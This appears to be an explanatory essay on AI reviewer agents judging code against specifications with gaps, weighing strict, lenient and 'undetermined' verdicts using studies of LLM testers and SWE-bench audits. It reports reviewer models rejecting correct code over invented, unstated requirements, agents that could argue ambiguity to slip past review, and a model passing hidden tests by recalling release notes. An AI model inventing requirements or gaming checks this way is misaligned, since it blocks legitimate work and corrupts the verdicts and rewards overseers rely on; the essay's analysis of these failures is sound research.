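# Pass, fail or undetermined: reviewing AI agents' work when the specification has gaps

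## What a specification gap is and what a reviewer can say about it

In specification-based review, one AI agent produces work, usually computer code, and a second agent, the reviewer, checks it against a specification, which is a written statement of what the work must do. A specification can be a one-line ticket, a bug report, a list of numbered rules or an industry standard of several hundred pages. The reviewer reads the specification, inspects or runs the work, and returns a verdict. In the simplest arrangement, a two-valued reviewer can return only pass or fail.

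Zietsman (2026) argues that even a capable model needs a specification to review code, because without one the writer and the reviewer both reason from the same code, and the review checks the code against itself rather than against anyone's intent. In one of Zietsman's small experiments, a function interpolated linearly between two known interest rates, where the bond-market convention is log-linear. Claude reviewed the function five times without a specification and missed the error each time. A test scenario that stated the convention caught it. Zietsman had planted the bugs and there were only a handful of them, so the detection rates mean little, but the reason for the miss is easy to see. The code was tidy and its arithmetic was sound, and nothing in it indicated that bond markets use a different method.

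Here the specification is the reviewer's only standard, so the reviewer may not fall back on its own taste or on a guess about what the author would probably like. But specifications leave things out. A specification gap is a point on which the specification is silent, ambiguous or contradictory, so that it does not settle whether the work conforms. At a gap, a reviewer can count the gap against the work, let the work pass, or ask for a completed specification before judging. It can also return a third verdict, "undetermined", and send the question to the specification's author or another human.

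### Silence, ambiguity and contradiction

An exact account of the difference between silence and ambiguity comes from telecommunications. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, studied the standards for 5G mobile networks, where prose procedures lay down how each piece of equipment must handle the messages it receives. They model the equipment as a state machine. Take a state s that the equipment can reach and a message m that can arrive there, and let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the standard allows. If Δ has exactly one member, the standard settles the case. If Δ is empty, no rule applies, and they speak of a gap. If Δ has two or more members, the text does apply but is loose enough to admit incompatible behaviours, and they speak of a fork. (Silence is the plainer word for their narrow sense of "gap", and it leaves "specification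 gap" free for the whole family.)

A gap in a specification can have large effects. For example, a core network can order a base station to release some of a phone's data sessions, each identified by a number. The standard has no rule for a number that matches no active session, and two open-source implementations handle this case differently without breaking any rule. OpenAirInterface skips the unmatched number, releases the other sessions and keeps the phone attached. srsRAN rejects the whole command and ends the phone's entire connection.

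Forks are harder to review than the count of next states suggests. In an example from Dang and colleagues, the standard for the internet's domain-name system requires a server to advance a serial number after an accepted update but does not fix by how much. After one update containing three changes, two server programs advanced the number by one and a third by three. If the standard's writers meant to leave the increment open, both behaviours conform and a reviewer should pass both. If they had one increment in mind and worded it loosely, one of the behaviours may be wrong. Δ has several members in both cases, so counting them does not tell the reviewer which case applies. Dang and colleagues accept that their model can locate an opening and name its form, but a human has to say whether it was deliberate.

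A specification's writers can fix a silence by adding a rule, and a fork by tightening the wording or stating that either behaviour is acceptable. Two experts both accepted 145 proposed openings as real, and a language model classified 105 of these as forks and 40 as silences. The model was instructed to choose silence when the evidence was unclear, so the true share of forks could well be higher.

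That study excludes contradictions, which it groups with defects that are present in the text. A reviewer can show a contradiction by quoting at least two sentences, but has no sentence to quote when the specification omits something. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction. The benchmark asks coding agents to write tests from specifications, and while building it the researchers had a model decide whether the work or the specification was at fault for each failure. The model may report a contradiction only if it copies out the conflicting sentence word for word. Under the researchers' instructions, the verdict is discarded if that sentence does not occur in the specification. If the text is vague or doesn't mention the point, the model must choose "underspecification".

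### What should "5-1" return?

The rest of this discussion uses a much smaller example. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave language models short tickets and examined the code the models wrote. One ticket asks for a function that expands a compact integer range "a-b" into the inclusive list [a, ..., b]. For example, "2-5" gives [2, 3, 4, 5], and a bare "7" gives [7]. The ticket doesn't say what the function should do with "5-1", where the start is larger than the end.

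Three behaviours are defensible. The function could raise an error, because a backwards range is probably a typing mistake and the caller should be told. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that version. The function could also return an empty list, because no integer is both at least 5 and at most 1, and another model-written version in the same study does this. Or it could count down and return [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], which starts at a, ends at b and includes both.

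The table shows the verdict on each behaviour, assuming the function is otherwise correct. The last row adds a behaviour that nobody would defend. In the column where the author completes the specification first, the verdicts follow the rule in Haeri and Ghelichi's full specification that the function raises an error if a is greater than b. The models writing the code never saw that specification.

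| Result for "5-1" | Reviewer counts the gap against the work | Reviewer lets the gap pass | Author completes the specification first | Reviewer may answer "undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | fail | pass | pass | undetermined |
| [ ] | fail | pass | fail | undetermined |
| [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] | fail | pass | fail | undetermined |
| [0] | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Because the full specification exists, we can classify the reviewers' mistakes. The reviewer that penalizes gaps produces a false alarm, a fail verdict on work that the author would accept, when it fails the error-raising version. The reviewer that ignores gaps produces a missed defect, a pass verdict on work that the author would reject, when it passes the empty list. The undetermined verdict avoids both mistakes here but leaves open whether to ship the function.

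Even this ticket is hard to classify. If "[a, ..., b]" applies only when a is no larger than b, the ticket doesn't cover "5-1". If it applies to any two integers, the ticket covers "5-1" but is ambiguous between the empty list and the countdown. The ticket would be contradictory if, for example, it included a rule that reversed ranges raise an error and a worked example in which "5-1" returns an empty list. The difference matters to the author who has to repair the ticket, but it doesn't change the reviewer's verdict.

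### Readings and verdicts

What the verdict does depend on is the set of admissible readings. An admissible reading is one way of completing or interpreting the specification that its text allows. Each reading is specific enough that a given piece of work either satisfies it or violates it. Call the set of them R. On the point of "5-1", R has three members: the function must raise an error, it must return an empty list, or it must count down. The three verdicts are then:

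- **Pass:** the work satisfies every reading in R.
- **Fail:** the work violates every reading in R.
- **Undetermined:** the work satisfies at least one reading in R and violates at least one other.

The error-raising function satisfies one reading and violates two, so it is undetermined. The function that returns [0] violates all three, so it fails.

The verdict depends on both the work and the specification, so a specification with a gap can still yield a definite verdict. If the function drops the last number and turns "2-5" into [2, 3, 4], it fails on every reading of the specification, however "5-1" should be handled. Or suppose a ticket asks for a list of user names but leaves it unclear whether they must be in alphabetical order. Code that sorts the names passes because it satisfies both readings, while code that leaves them unsorted is undetermined. A careful agent can sometimes avoid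 the problem by writing code that satisfies every reading, but it cannot do so with "5-1", since no function can both raise an error and return a list for the same input.

A two-valued reviewer must either pass or fail work that satisfies only some of the readings in R. A strict policy penalizes gaps by requiring the work w to satisfy every reading in R, while a lenient policy ignores gaps by requiring w to satisfy at least one. As long as R has at least one member, both policies pass work that satisfies every reading and fail work that satisfies none. If w satisfies some readings but not others, the strict policy fails it and the lenient policy passes it. The two policies therefore differ on exactly the undetermined cases. If R has only one member, there are no such cases and the policies always agree.

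A contradictory specification, taken as a whole, may allow no reading at all. R would then be empty, so any work would satisfy every reading and also violate every reading, and it would both pass and fail under the definition. Counting each way of resolving the conflict as a reading avoids this problem. In the ticket whose rule and example disagree, one reading follows the rule and another follows the example.

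The definition has a precedent in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves or refutes properties of systems mathematically. *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) deals with designs in which some facts are left open and marked "?". A completion of the design replaces every "?" with true or false. Under the paper's "thorough semantics", a requirement is true of the design if it holds in every completion, false if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise. A reviewer has finished work and an incomplete requirement, rather than an incomplete design and an exact requirement, but the same logic applies. The reviewer considers every way of filling the gaps and checks whether the result is always the same.

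The definition cannot supply R, so somebody has to decide which readings the text allows. Under the strict instructions of Egashira and colleagues, the work is at fault if the most natural interpretation of the specification should have led to the right behaviour, even if the specification never states that behaviour. This rule shrinks R towards a single member, so many apparent gaps disappear. At the other extreme, a reviewer might accept the reading that the author does not care what happens on "5-1". Then even [0] satisfies one member of R, and its verdict changes from fail to undetermined. Two reviewers can therefore apply the same definition correctly and still disagree about a case, because one finds a reading far-fetched and the other does not.

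### Other reasons for not deciding

Abstention is the general term for any refusal to answer pass or fail. The cause may be a specification gap, missing evidence, a broken environment, or a reviewer unable to work out an answer that the specification does settle. None of the four produces a verdict, but each requires a different fix to get one.

The first case is missing evidence. Suppose the ticket does include the rule that "5-1" raises an error, but the reviewer's test log breaks off before the relevant test. The rule is clear, so its author has nothing to add, and somebody must find the rest of the log. In their classification scheme, Egashira and colleagues label a failure "unknown" when the record and the specification together give too little information, and send it to manual review. Failures that the specification itself causes go to whoever edits it.

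A test does not give a fair result in a broken environment, such as a sandbox that has no network or cannot install a required package. The same scheme has a separate label for this, and its instructions forbid treating a missing network as evidence about either the work or the specification. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark study in which three models vote on whether specifications are precise enough, applies the same principle to the reviewers by counting an outage at a model's provider as an infrastructure fault, not a vote. The remedy is to fix the environment and run the review again.

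In the remaining case, the reviewer has a clear rule, a full record and a working machine but still cannot tell whether the work follows the rule. Code-analysis tools had this problem before language models did. In OASIS's *Change draft for #317* (2019), a mailing-list exchange about a common format for such tools' results, committee members discuss two kinds of inconclusive result. "Open" is for a tool that works by proof and has proved neither a violation nor its absence. "Review" is for a tool that is not sophisticated enough to check the rule at all, such as an accessibility checker that cannot judge whether a page relies on colour alone to mark important information. One member wrote that she still found the two hard to tell apart. The reply distinguished them by what the user should do next. An "open" result calls for adding assertions to the code so that the tool can finish its proof,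 and a "review" result calls for a person to look, so neither requires rewriting the rule.

Menghi and colleagues describe a precise version of the same failure. It occurs in a method, simpler than the thorough semantics, that computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts. For the formula "p or not p", where p is "?", this method returns "?", because the negation of "?" is "?" and "or" takes the higher of the two values, which are both "?". Yet every completion makes the formula true. A reviewer that goes through a specification clause by clause can make the same mistake if it notices an unclear word and answers "undetermined" without checking whether the work is right under both meanings. The simpler method errs only by returning "?" too often. Whenever it answers true or false, the thorough semantics agrees, but there is no such guarantee for a language model.

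The scheme in *TestSuiteBench* has no label for this last cause. A model that has all the information but can't work out the answer must either guess or pick "unknown", which stands for missing information. A system that lets its reviewer answer "undetermined" has the same problem unless it gives the other causes their own labels. Without those labels, the author will receive questions that the specification already answers.

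A specification that clearly demands the wrong thing does not have a gap. Zietsman distinguishes defects that nobody has yet specified from defects in the specification itself, where the text is consistent and precise but describes a system its users do not need. A reviewer held to that text will correctly report that the work conforms.

### How common gaps are

The best-known count of specification gaps concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and must change the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, each annotator had to imagine being an experienced engineer with access to the whole codebase but no chance to ask for clarification,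 and to grade the issue text from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the requirements were clear. A 1 meant there were blanks to fill in, but the issue had a sensible interpretation. A 2 meant the issue was vague and it was unclear what a successful solution would look like. A 3 meant the issue was almost impossible to understand without more information. Grades 2 and 3 counted as severe.

The annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified. That figure is probably too high, as OpenAI concedes. Three people graded each task and the most severe grade stood, so one annotator was enough to flag it. The average annotator's flagging rate could therefore be anywhere from about 13%, a third of the total, to the full 38.3%. But the count also leaves out every issue graded 1, where the annotator found blanks but thought there was a sensible way to fill them. On a generous view of R, some of those are gaps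 too.

In one of the severe cases the annotators looked at, a scikit-learn user reported that a function ignores its "copy" parameter and asked whether they were missing something. An engineer could make the parameter work, remove it, or explain that the behaviour is intended. None of these would pass the hidden test, which requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent never sees.

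Gaps also turn up in documents meant to guide users and builders, not only in bug reports like these, which are not specifications and were not written with a reviewer in mind. Egashira and colleagues found that developers' own documentation for a selection of programs was severely underspecified. They therefore had an agent draft new specifications from each program's test suite, describing every tested behaviour. Even those drafts needed repeated rounds of trying them out, working out which failures the text had caused, and repairing it before the text caused fewer than 5% of the failures among generated tests.

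Human screening has not removed the problem from SWE-bench either. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of model judges to look for tests that require more than the task description supports. The panel flagged 23% of the 500 tasks that had passed OpenAI's screening, and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and judged roughly 30% of its tasks to be flawed, according to The Decoder. *TestJack* (2026) counts underspecified prompts across several coding benchmarks.

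These numbers all depend on the judge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, three models read the same specifications, code and hidden tests, and judged whether each specification was specific enough. GLM-5.2 rejected 10.6% of the specifications, Claude Fable 5 12.0%, and GPT-5.6 21.5%.

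## The case for counting a gap against the work

A strict reviewer passes work only if it satisfies every admissible reading of the specification, so it will fail some work that the author would have accepted. Defenders of the strict policy know this and think the policy is still worthwhile.

The main argument for counting a gap against the work is that a wrongful pass can do much more harm than a wrongful fail. Suppose some work satisfies one reading of the specification and violates another, and whoever wrote the specification would accept the work with probability p. Let F be the loss from a wrongful fail, which covers the rework or the time someone spends overruling the verdict, and let M be the loss from a wrongful pass. Failing the work then has an expected loss of pF and passing it an expected loss of (1 − p)M, so a reviewer who can only pass or fail the work should fail it whenever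 p is below M/(M + F). Allowing escalation changes the calculation, because escalation carries its own loss. If a missed defect is fifty times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. Code that moves money is an example, since an agent can rewrite the function in minutes but a wrong payment may take weeks to recover. At a real gap, the reviewer has little to base p on and will seldom be 98% sure that the work is acceptable.

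A wrongful pass does more harm when verdicts are also used to train the agent, because it rewards the agent for producing the defect. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades agents' work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria the work must meet. Such verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. By default, SAURON marks a criterion as met only if evidence it has checked supports that verdict, and as unmet if its budget runs out first. This default deals with missing evidence, whereas a specification gap is a missing rule, but the same reasoning suggests that work should pass only when there are grounds for passing it.

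A strict default also gives authors a reason to write things down. If tickets keep coming back, their author will learn to include the rule for "5-1". This need not take much effort. In the eight core tasks that Haeri and Ghelichi built for their study of test writing, a full specification averages under five rules. A model could draft most of them, and a human had to add or correct only five rules across all eight tasks. But this argument depends on the failure reaching the author. In an automated loop, it goes to the agent that wrote the code, which has no authority to change the specification.

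The last argument is that counting gaps against the work discourages evasion. Tickets are written in ordinary prose, which is loose enough that a motivated reader can find an ambiguity in almost any of them. If unclear text earns a pass, an agent gains by arguing that the text is unclear. If it earns a third verdict, a reviewer can use that verdict to avoid hard cases. A strict reviewer fails the work when the text is unclear, so the agent gains nothing by arguing that it is. Removing the third verdict would not be enough, because a lenient reviewer limited to pass and fail would still pass the work when the text is unclear.

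These arguments assume a reviewer that fails work only for violating a reading the text really allows. Reviewers in practice do something rather different.

### What a tester does where the ticket is silent

The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi, the source of the integer-range ticket. They built 26 small Python tasks, each with a short ticket, a trusted reference implementation and a test suite that no model sees. In 18 of the tasks, the ticket leaves out edge cases; these tasks also have a full specification, split into rules. A code model writes the function from the ticket alone. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main study, then writes tests for it under one of two prompts.

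The informed tester gets the ticket and the rules, and writes one test per rule. The uninformed tester gets only the ticket and writes the same number of tests, with instructions to include invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. Neither sees the code. A model then repairs the function using the failed tests, and the final version counts as right if it passes the hidden suite.

The uninformed tester is in the same position as a strict reviewer facing a gap in the specification. It has been told to test edge cases, but the text it was given doesn't settle what should happen in them.

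On the eight core tasks, 30 of 48 functions had bugs. The informed tester caught all 30, but the uninformed tester caught only 18, even though it had been told to be demanding. The repair step then fully fixed only 11 of those 18, because an incomplete set of failing tests leads to an incomplete fix.

Haeri and Ghelichi tested for false alarms on three functions with trickier behaviour: one that names spreadsheet columns, one that capitalises titles and one that collapses ranges of numbers. The informed tester never rejected correct code, but the uninformed tester did so in 33% of its checks. All of those rejections came from one input to the column function, which turns a positive integer into a column name. In three independent attempts, the uninformed tester required the function to raise an error for 0, whereas the reference implementation returns an empty string. The full specification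 covers only positive integers, so the tester failed correct code for breaking an unwritten rule.

Three wrong expectations about one function are weak evidence for a headline figure. A larger check used eight functions from Python's standard library. Haeri and Ghelichi described them in vague tickets under new names, so that the models could not recall the originals, and judged correctness by the behavior of the real library functions. Two uninformed test suites checked each of 17 correct implementations and rejected the code in 23 of 34 checks (68%). The informed tester rejected no correct code and caught every bug, while the uninformed tester caught 83%.

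A test needs an expected value, and where the ticket doesn't specify one, the tester supplies whatever seems sensible. On the standard-library tasks, the uninformed tester's expected values were right 80% of the time, but a single wrong value is enough to fail a correct function. If a suite has five tests, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the suite would reject roughly 67% of correct functions. Five is an assumption, close to the average on the core tasks, and real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how a few guesses can make a suite unreliable as an acceptance check.

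In the most extreme case, the functions came from a Python library that handles version numbers. The uninformed tester assumed, for example, that a malformed version string should raise an error, but the library returns it unchanged. The tester failed all 14 buggy implementations and both correct ones. Two correct programs are too few to estimate how often correct work would fail, but failing correct and buggy programs alike is what the strict policy prescribes where the specification has a gap.

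One difference, however, weakens the argument from cost. A perfectly strict reviewer would fail all three defensible answers to "5-1", whereas Haeri and Ghelichi's uninformed tester picked one reading and enforced it. Such a reviewer fails work that departs from its guess and passes work that shares it, so it can miss defects as easily as raise false alarms. In their duration-formatting task, the author's rules omit units that are zero, so an hour is "1h". The uninformed tester, which had no such rule, required "1h 0m 0s". The repair step then worked towards the wrong target, and none of the final versions was correct, whereas all of them were correct with the informed tester.

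Neither tester raised a false alarm on five validation tasks written after the main study, six tasks with edge cases fixed by published standards, or seven functions from machine-learning libraries. But on the published-standard tasks, the uninformed tester caught only 32% of the bugs. It avoided wrong guesses about the edge cases largely by not testing them. On the core tasks, false alarms also depended on which model wrote the uninformed tests. Claude Opus 4.8 never rejected correct code but missed half the bugs, while GPT-5.5 caught 93% of the bugs but rejected correct code 56% of the time. Once they had the rules, both models caught every bug with no false alarms.

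Haeri and Ghelichi also asked a model to derive the missing rules from the ticket. With a plain request, the rules caught 47% of the bugs and raised no false alarms. When the request prioritized errors and boundaries, detection rose to 100%, but the model also invented rules, and false alarms rose to 33%. One invented rule made a Roman-numeral parser case-sensitive, so a test rejected "iv", which the reference accepts.

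All this applies to tickets with gaps. The rules brought no advantage on 24 problems from HumanEval, a public set of short, well-specified Python exercises that left little for a tester to invent.

### Reviewers that answer yes or no

Unlike Haeri and Ghelichi's testers, who ran the code, many reviewers only read it. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) showed models a requirement and a correct solution and asked whether the code met the requirement. They tried three prompts on more than 700 problems from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. In the first prompt, they asked only for yes or no. In the second, they also asked for an explanation, and in the third, for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no.

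That design can reveal false alarms but not missed defects. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) therefore paired each correct solution with a buggy one and tested five models. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval solutions that each model rejected in the two studies.

| Study and model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
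| 2025: GPT-4o | 47.6% | 78.0% | 89.0% |
| 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| 2026: GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| 2026: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| 2026: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| 2026: Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| 2026: Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

The exact rejection rates are not very reliable. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct solutions in one study and 26.2% in the other, on the same benchmark and with the same kind of prompt. The models are also old. The direction of the prompt's effect is more consistent. On HumanEval, every model rejected more correct code when it also had to propose a fix than when it only gave a verdict. On MBPP, the 2026 rates for the longest prompt ranged from 39.6% for Gemini to 88.2% for Llama.

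The stricter prompts caught more bugs. On HumanEval, Claude's rate of missed defects fell from 2.44% with the shortest prompt to 0.61% with the longest, and GPT-4o's fell from 2.44% to zero. Jin and Chen conclude that if a wrongful pass is unacceptable, a team may reasonably choose the stricter prompt and accept the extra rejections.

In their counts for MBPP, the longest prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 missed defects but raised its false alarms from 184 to 451. That is about 14 more false alarms for each additional defect caught, so the stricter prompt is worth using only if a missed defect does more harm than 14 false alarms. For payment code it surely does. But half of the programs in this data set are buggy by design. If nine in ten submissions were sound and the error rates stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 126 false alarms per defect, so the case for the stricter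 prompt weakens as agents produce fewer defects.

The 2025 study doesn't report how many of its wrongful rejections involved gaps, but the 2026 study allows an estimate. Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrongful rejections by their main reason. In 14.1% of them, the reason was a requirement that the text did not contain. In 48.2% it was an alleged logic error, often without an input on which the code would fail. Mistaken claims about boundaries made up 13.2% and misreadings of the requirement 11.7%. The remaining 12.8% include some complaints that also involve gaps, such as worries about edge cases the text never mentions and assumptions about input types. By these categories, between 14% and 27% of the wrongful rejections involve unstated requirements.

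These studies are weaker evidence against the strict policy than their headline rates suggest. Most of the wrongful rejections are plain mistakes about code, such as misreading a loop, that a model would make under any policy for gaps. But Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's reference solution may be only one of several valid answers to a requirement. In that case, a model that rejects it may have read the requirement differently rather than misread the code.

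Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight still older models judge Java and Python functions, then examined a sample of the mistakes by hand. The most common cause of wrongful rejections, at 33%, was hallucination, such as a complaint about a statement that did not appear in the code. Ambiguous requirements caused 27% of the wrongful passes. This supports counting a gap against the work, because those models often let faulty work through when the text was vague.

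### Hidden tests that enforce unstated details

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark for coding agents made up of the 500 tasks that passed OpenAI's human screening. Each task's hidden tests come from the change that the project's developers actually made, so they can require details missing from the task description.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found material faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention. Because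 the sample was selected for difficulty, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

One of these tasks is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name. A solution that reads type hints correctly but gives its function another name fails before the tests check any behaviour. In another task, the original change fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

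The audit also weakens the claim that such a gate is hard to evade. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the description does not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Such a gate therefore favours memory over skill, because an agent can pass it by having seen the answer, though not by claiming that the specification is ambiguous.

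OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the estimate that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with access to each project's code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249. The main faults included overly strict tests, and prompts that omitted requirements that the tests enforced but nobody could reasonably infer.

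Access to the code matters because the agents could often settle an apparent ambiguity from nearby code and the project's conventions. A reviewer with only the written specification would find more gaps than they did. The audit also found the opposite fault, low-coverage tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A gate can require a function name that nobody mentioned and still fail to check whether the feature works. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

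### Readings that are too literal

The models in Jin and Chen's studies are old, and better ones may no longer behave the same way. In a more recent test by Sanayei and colleagues, SAURON, using GPT-5.6 Sol as its underlying model, graded 2,586 criteria for 100 personal-assistant tasks. Its grades differed from those of human annotators on only 65 criteria, or 2.5%.

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 disagreements by hand and found that in 48, SAURON had applied a criterion more strictly than the annotators. In 34 of these, it marked a criterion as unmet because of literal wording or one subclause, while the annotators thought the criterion was satisfied as a whole. The other 14 involved criteria that describe forbidden behaviour, and SAURON counted an action as a violation where the annotators did not. Six disagreements came from overly lenient readings, and only two came from the rule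 that unresolved criteria count as unmet.

One criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave "next billing May 22", and SAURON failed it for the missing year. Under strict review, SAURON was arguably right, since the criterion includes a year and the report does not. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the criterion's author wanted, and the annotators' view is only indirect evidence of that.

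Overly strict readings affected fewer than 2% of the criteria, far below any rate in Jin and Chen's tables, which is encouraging for strict reviewers. But a rubric with some 26 criteria per task leaves much less open than a one-line ticket, so the rate is weak evidence of how the same system would treat "5-1". The types of error are more informative, because in 62 of the 65 cases the dispute was about how to read the criterion rather than about the evidence. A stronger model with better access to evidence had removed most of the other errors, but these disagreements remained.

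### Is a false alarm cheap?

Defenders of strict review have a good reply to such numbers. When a fail is a false alarm, somebody sees it, reads the reason and overrules it, whereas a missed defect stays hidden until it does damage. On this view, even a high rate of false alarms is tolerable.

The reply holds when someone who knows the intended behaviour sees the verdict before anything acts on it, and the verdict includes a reason they can check. The author can answer "Fails because '5-1' returns an empty list and the ticket has no rule for reversed ranges" in seconds, but may need an hour to answer "The logic is flawed". Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to cite the exact clause that the code violates and give an input on which it goes wrong. This would make it hard for a reviewer to present an invented requirement as a stated one. Some errors are visible even without this requirement.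 In 61 of GPT-4o's answers, the explanation contradicted the verdict, and 93% of those answers rejected code that the explanation described as correct.

Running the code can also overturn wrongful rejections. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the reviewer's proposed fix alongside the original program. If both pass the tests and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to a pass. Averaged over five models, this cut wrongful rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, though missed defects rose slightly for most of the models. The filter relies on the benchmark's test suite, but where a specification has a gap, either no such suite exists or its tests rest on someone's guess about the missing requirement.

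The number of false alarms matters as well. If 90 of 100 submissions were sound, a reviewer with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's HumanEval rates under the longest prompt would issue about 42 fails, and about 32 of them would be false alarms. A developer who finds that three in four rejections are wrong will soon stop reading them, and real defects will get through. Haeri and Ghelichi make the same point about a gate that rejects good code a third of the time.

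In many systems, no person reads the fail. In a repair loop, a wrongful fail goes straight back to an agent, which changes correct code to satisfy the reviewer, as happened with "1h 0m 0s". In reinforcement learning, it penalises good work, so it makes the reward wrong just as a wrongful pass does. On a benchmark, it lowers the score, and people are likely to conclude that the model was not good enough. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after the benchmark came out, and reports that finding the faults took several extensive rounds of human labelling.

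## The case for letting a gap pass

A reviewer that fails a function for returning an empty list on "5-1" cannot cite a rule the function breaks, because the ticket contains none. Defenders of the lenient policy therefore think the function should pass. They argue that implementers may choose any behavior the specification does not forbid, so a reviewer who objects is adding a requirement, which only the specification's author has the authority to do.

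Every specification also leaves far more open than it settles. The range ticket doesn't fix the algorithm, the variable names or the wording of an error message. An author who delegates the work also delegates those choices, which is much of the point of delegating. If a reviewer may object to any of them, the agent has to satisfy the reviewer's preferences as well as the ticket, as happened when the tester required "1h 0m 0s". If the author cares about "5-1", they can add one line to the ticket. It is hard to see why the agent's work should fail for lack of a line the agent couldn't add.

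Long before AI agents wrote code, computer scientists worked out versions of this position that are more careful than the slogan "whatever is not forbidden is allowed."

### Inputs that should never occur

A logic program is a set of rules, and running it checks whether a statement follows from them. The usual theory sorts statements into true ones, which should succeed, and false ones, which should fail. Naish (2005), in *A three-valued semantics for logic programmers*, adds "inadmissible" statements, which should not come up and for which any behaviour is acceptable.

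Naish's main example is a program that merges two sorted lists of numbers into one. Suppose it is given [2, 3] and [2, 1], the second of which is not sorted. If the program takes from the first list when the two front numbers are equal, it produces [2, 2, 1, 3]; if it takes from the second, it produces [2, 1, 2, 3]. On sorted lists, the two versions always agree. In Naish's view, programmers don't know which result their code gives for unsorted lists and don't care. The method for checking a program therefore requires that the rules prove every true statement and no false one, but sets no requirement for inadmissible statements, such as those about merging unsorted lists.

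Having to call such cases either right or wrong causes false alarms. Naish describes a debugger that asks the programmer whether a result is right and stores the answer. If the programmer, forced to choose, approves [2, 1, 2, 3] and later rewrites the program to return [2, 2, 1, 3], the debugger will report a bug that isn't there, because it treats the arbitrary "yes" as a requirement.

But some part of the system is still at fault for the unsorted list. If the inputs are [2, 3] and [1, 2] and the result is [2, 1, 2, 3], the merge program has a bug. If the second input is [2, 1], the bug is in whatever code passed it on. Naish can excuse the merge program in the second case because its callers are responsible for passing sorted lists. Whether "5-1" is inadmissible in this sense depends on whether some other part of the system is responsible for keeping reversed ranges out. If the function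 reads what users type into a form, no other part has that responsibility.

Earlier three-valued accounts used the third value for computations that never finish. *Truth versus Information in Logic Programming* (Naish and Søndergaard, 2013) contrasts this with Naish's third value, which it associates with underspecification and the programmer's intent. Naish reads the value as "don't care" but remarks that "don't know" is the better reading in some contexts. A reviewer has a reason to pass the function if the author doesn't care about "5-1", but not if the author hasn't thought about it.

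### Silence in conformance testing

Model-based testing checks a running system against a formal model of what it may do. One of its standard definitions of conformance is ioco, short for input-output conformance. Write i for the system and s for the specification, and let a trace σ be a sequence of inputs and outputs, where "no output" counts as an output. Then

i ioco s if, for every trace σ in s, out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).

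After any behavior the specification describes, the system may produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. If the specification allows several, the system may produce any of them and need not produce them all.

The condition covers only traces that occur in s. If the specification has no transition for an input, no trace in s continues with that input, so nothing the system does next can violate the definition. Janssen and Tretmans (2019) say in *Matching Implementations to Specifications* that the missing input leaves freedom to the implementer. For a range function whose model omits "5-1", the rule accepts an error, an empty list, a countdown and even [0]. A reviewer who passes work that satisfies at least one admissible reading would be stricter and reject [0], because none of the three readings of the ticket supports it.

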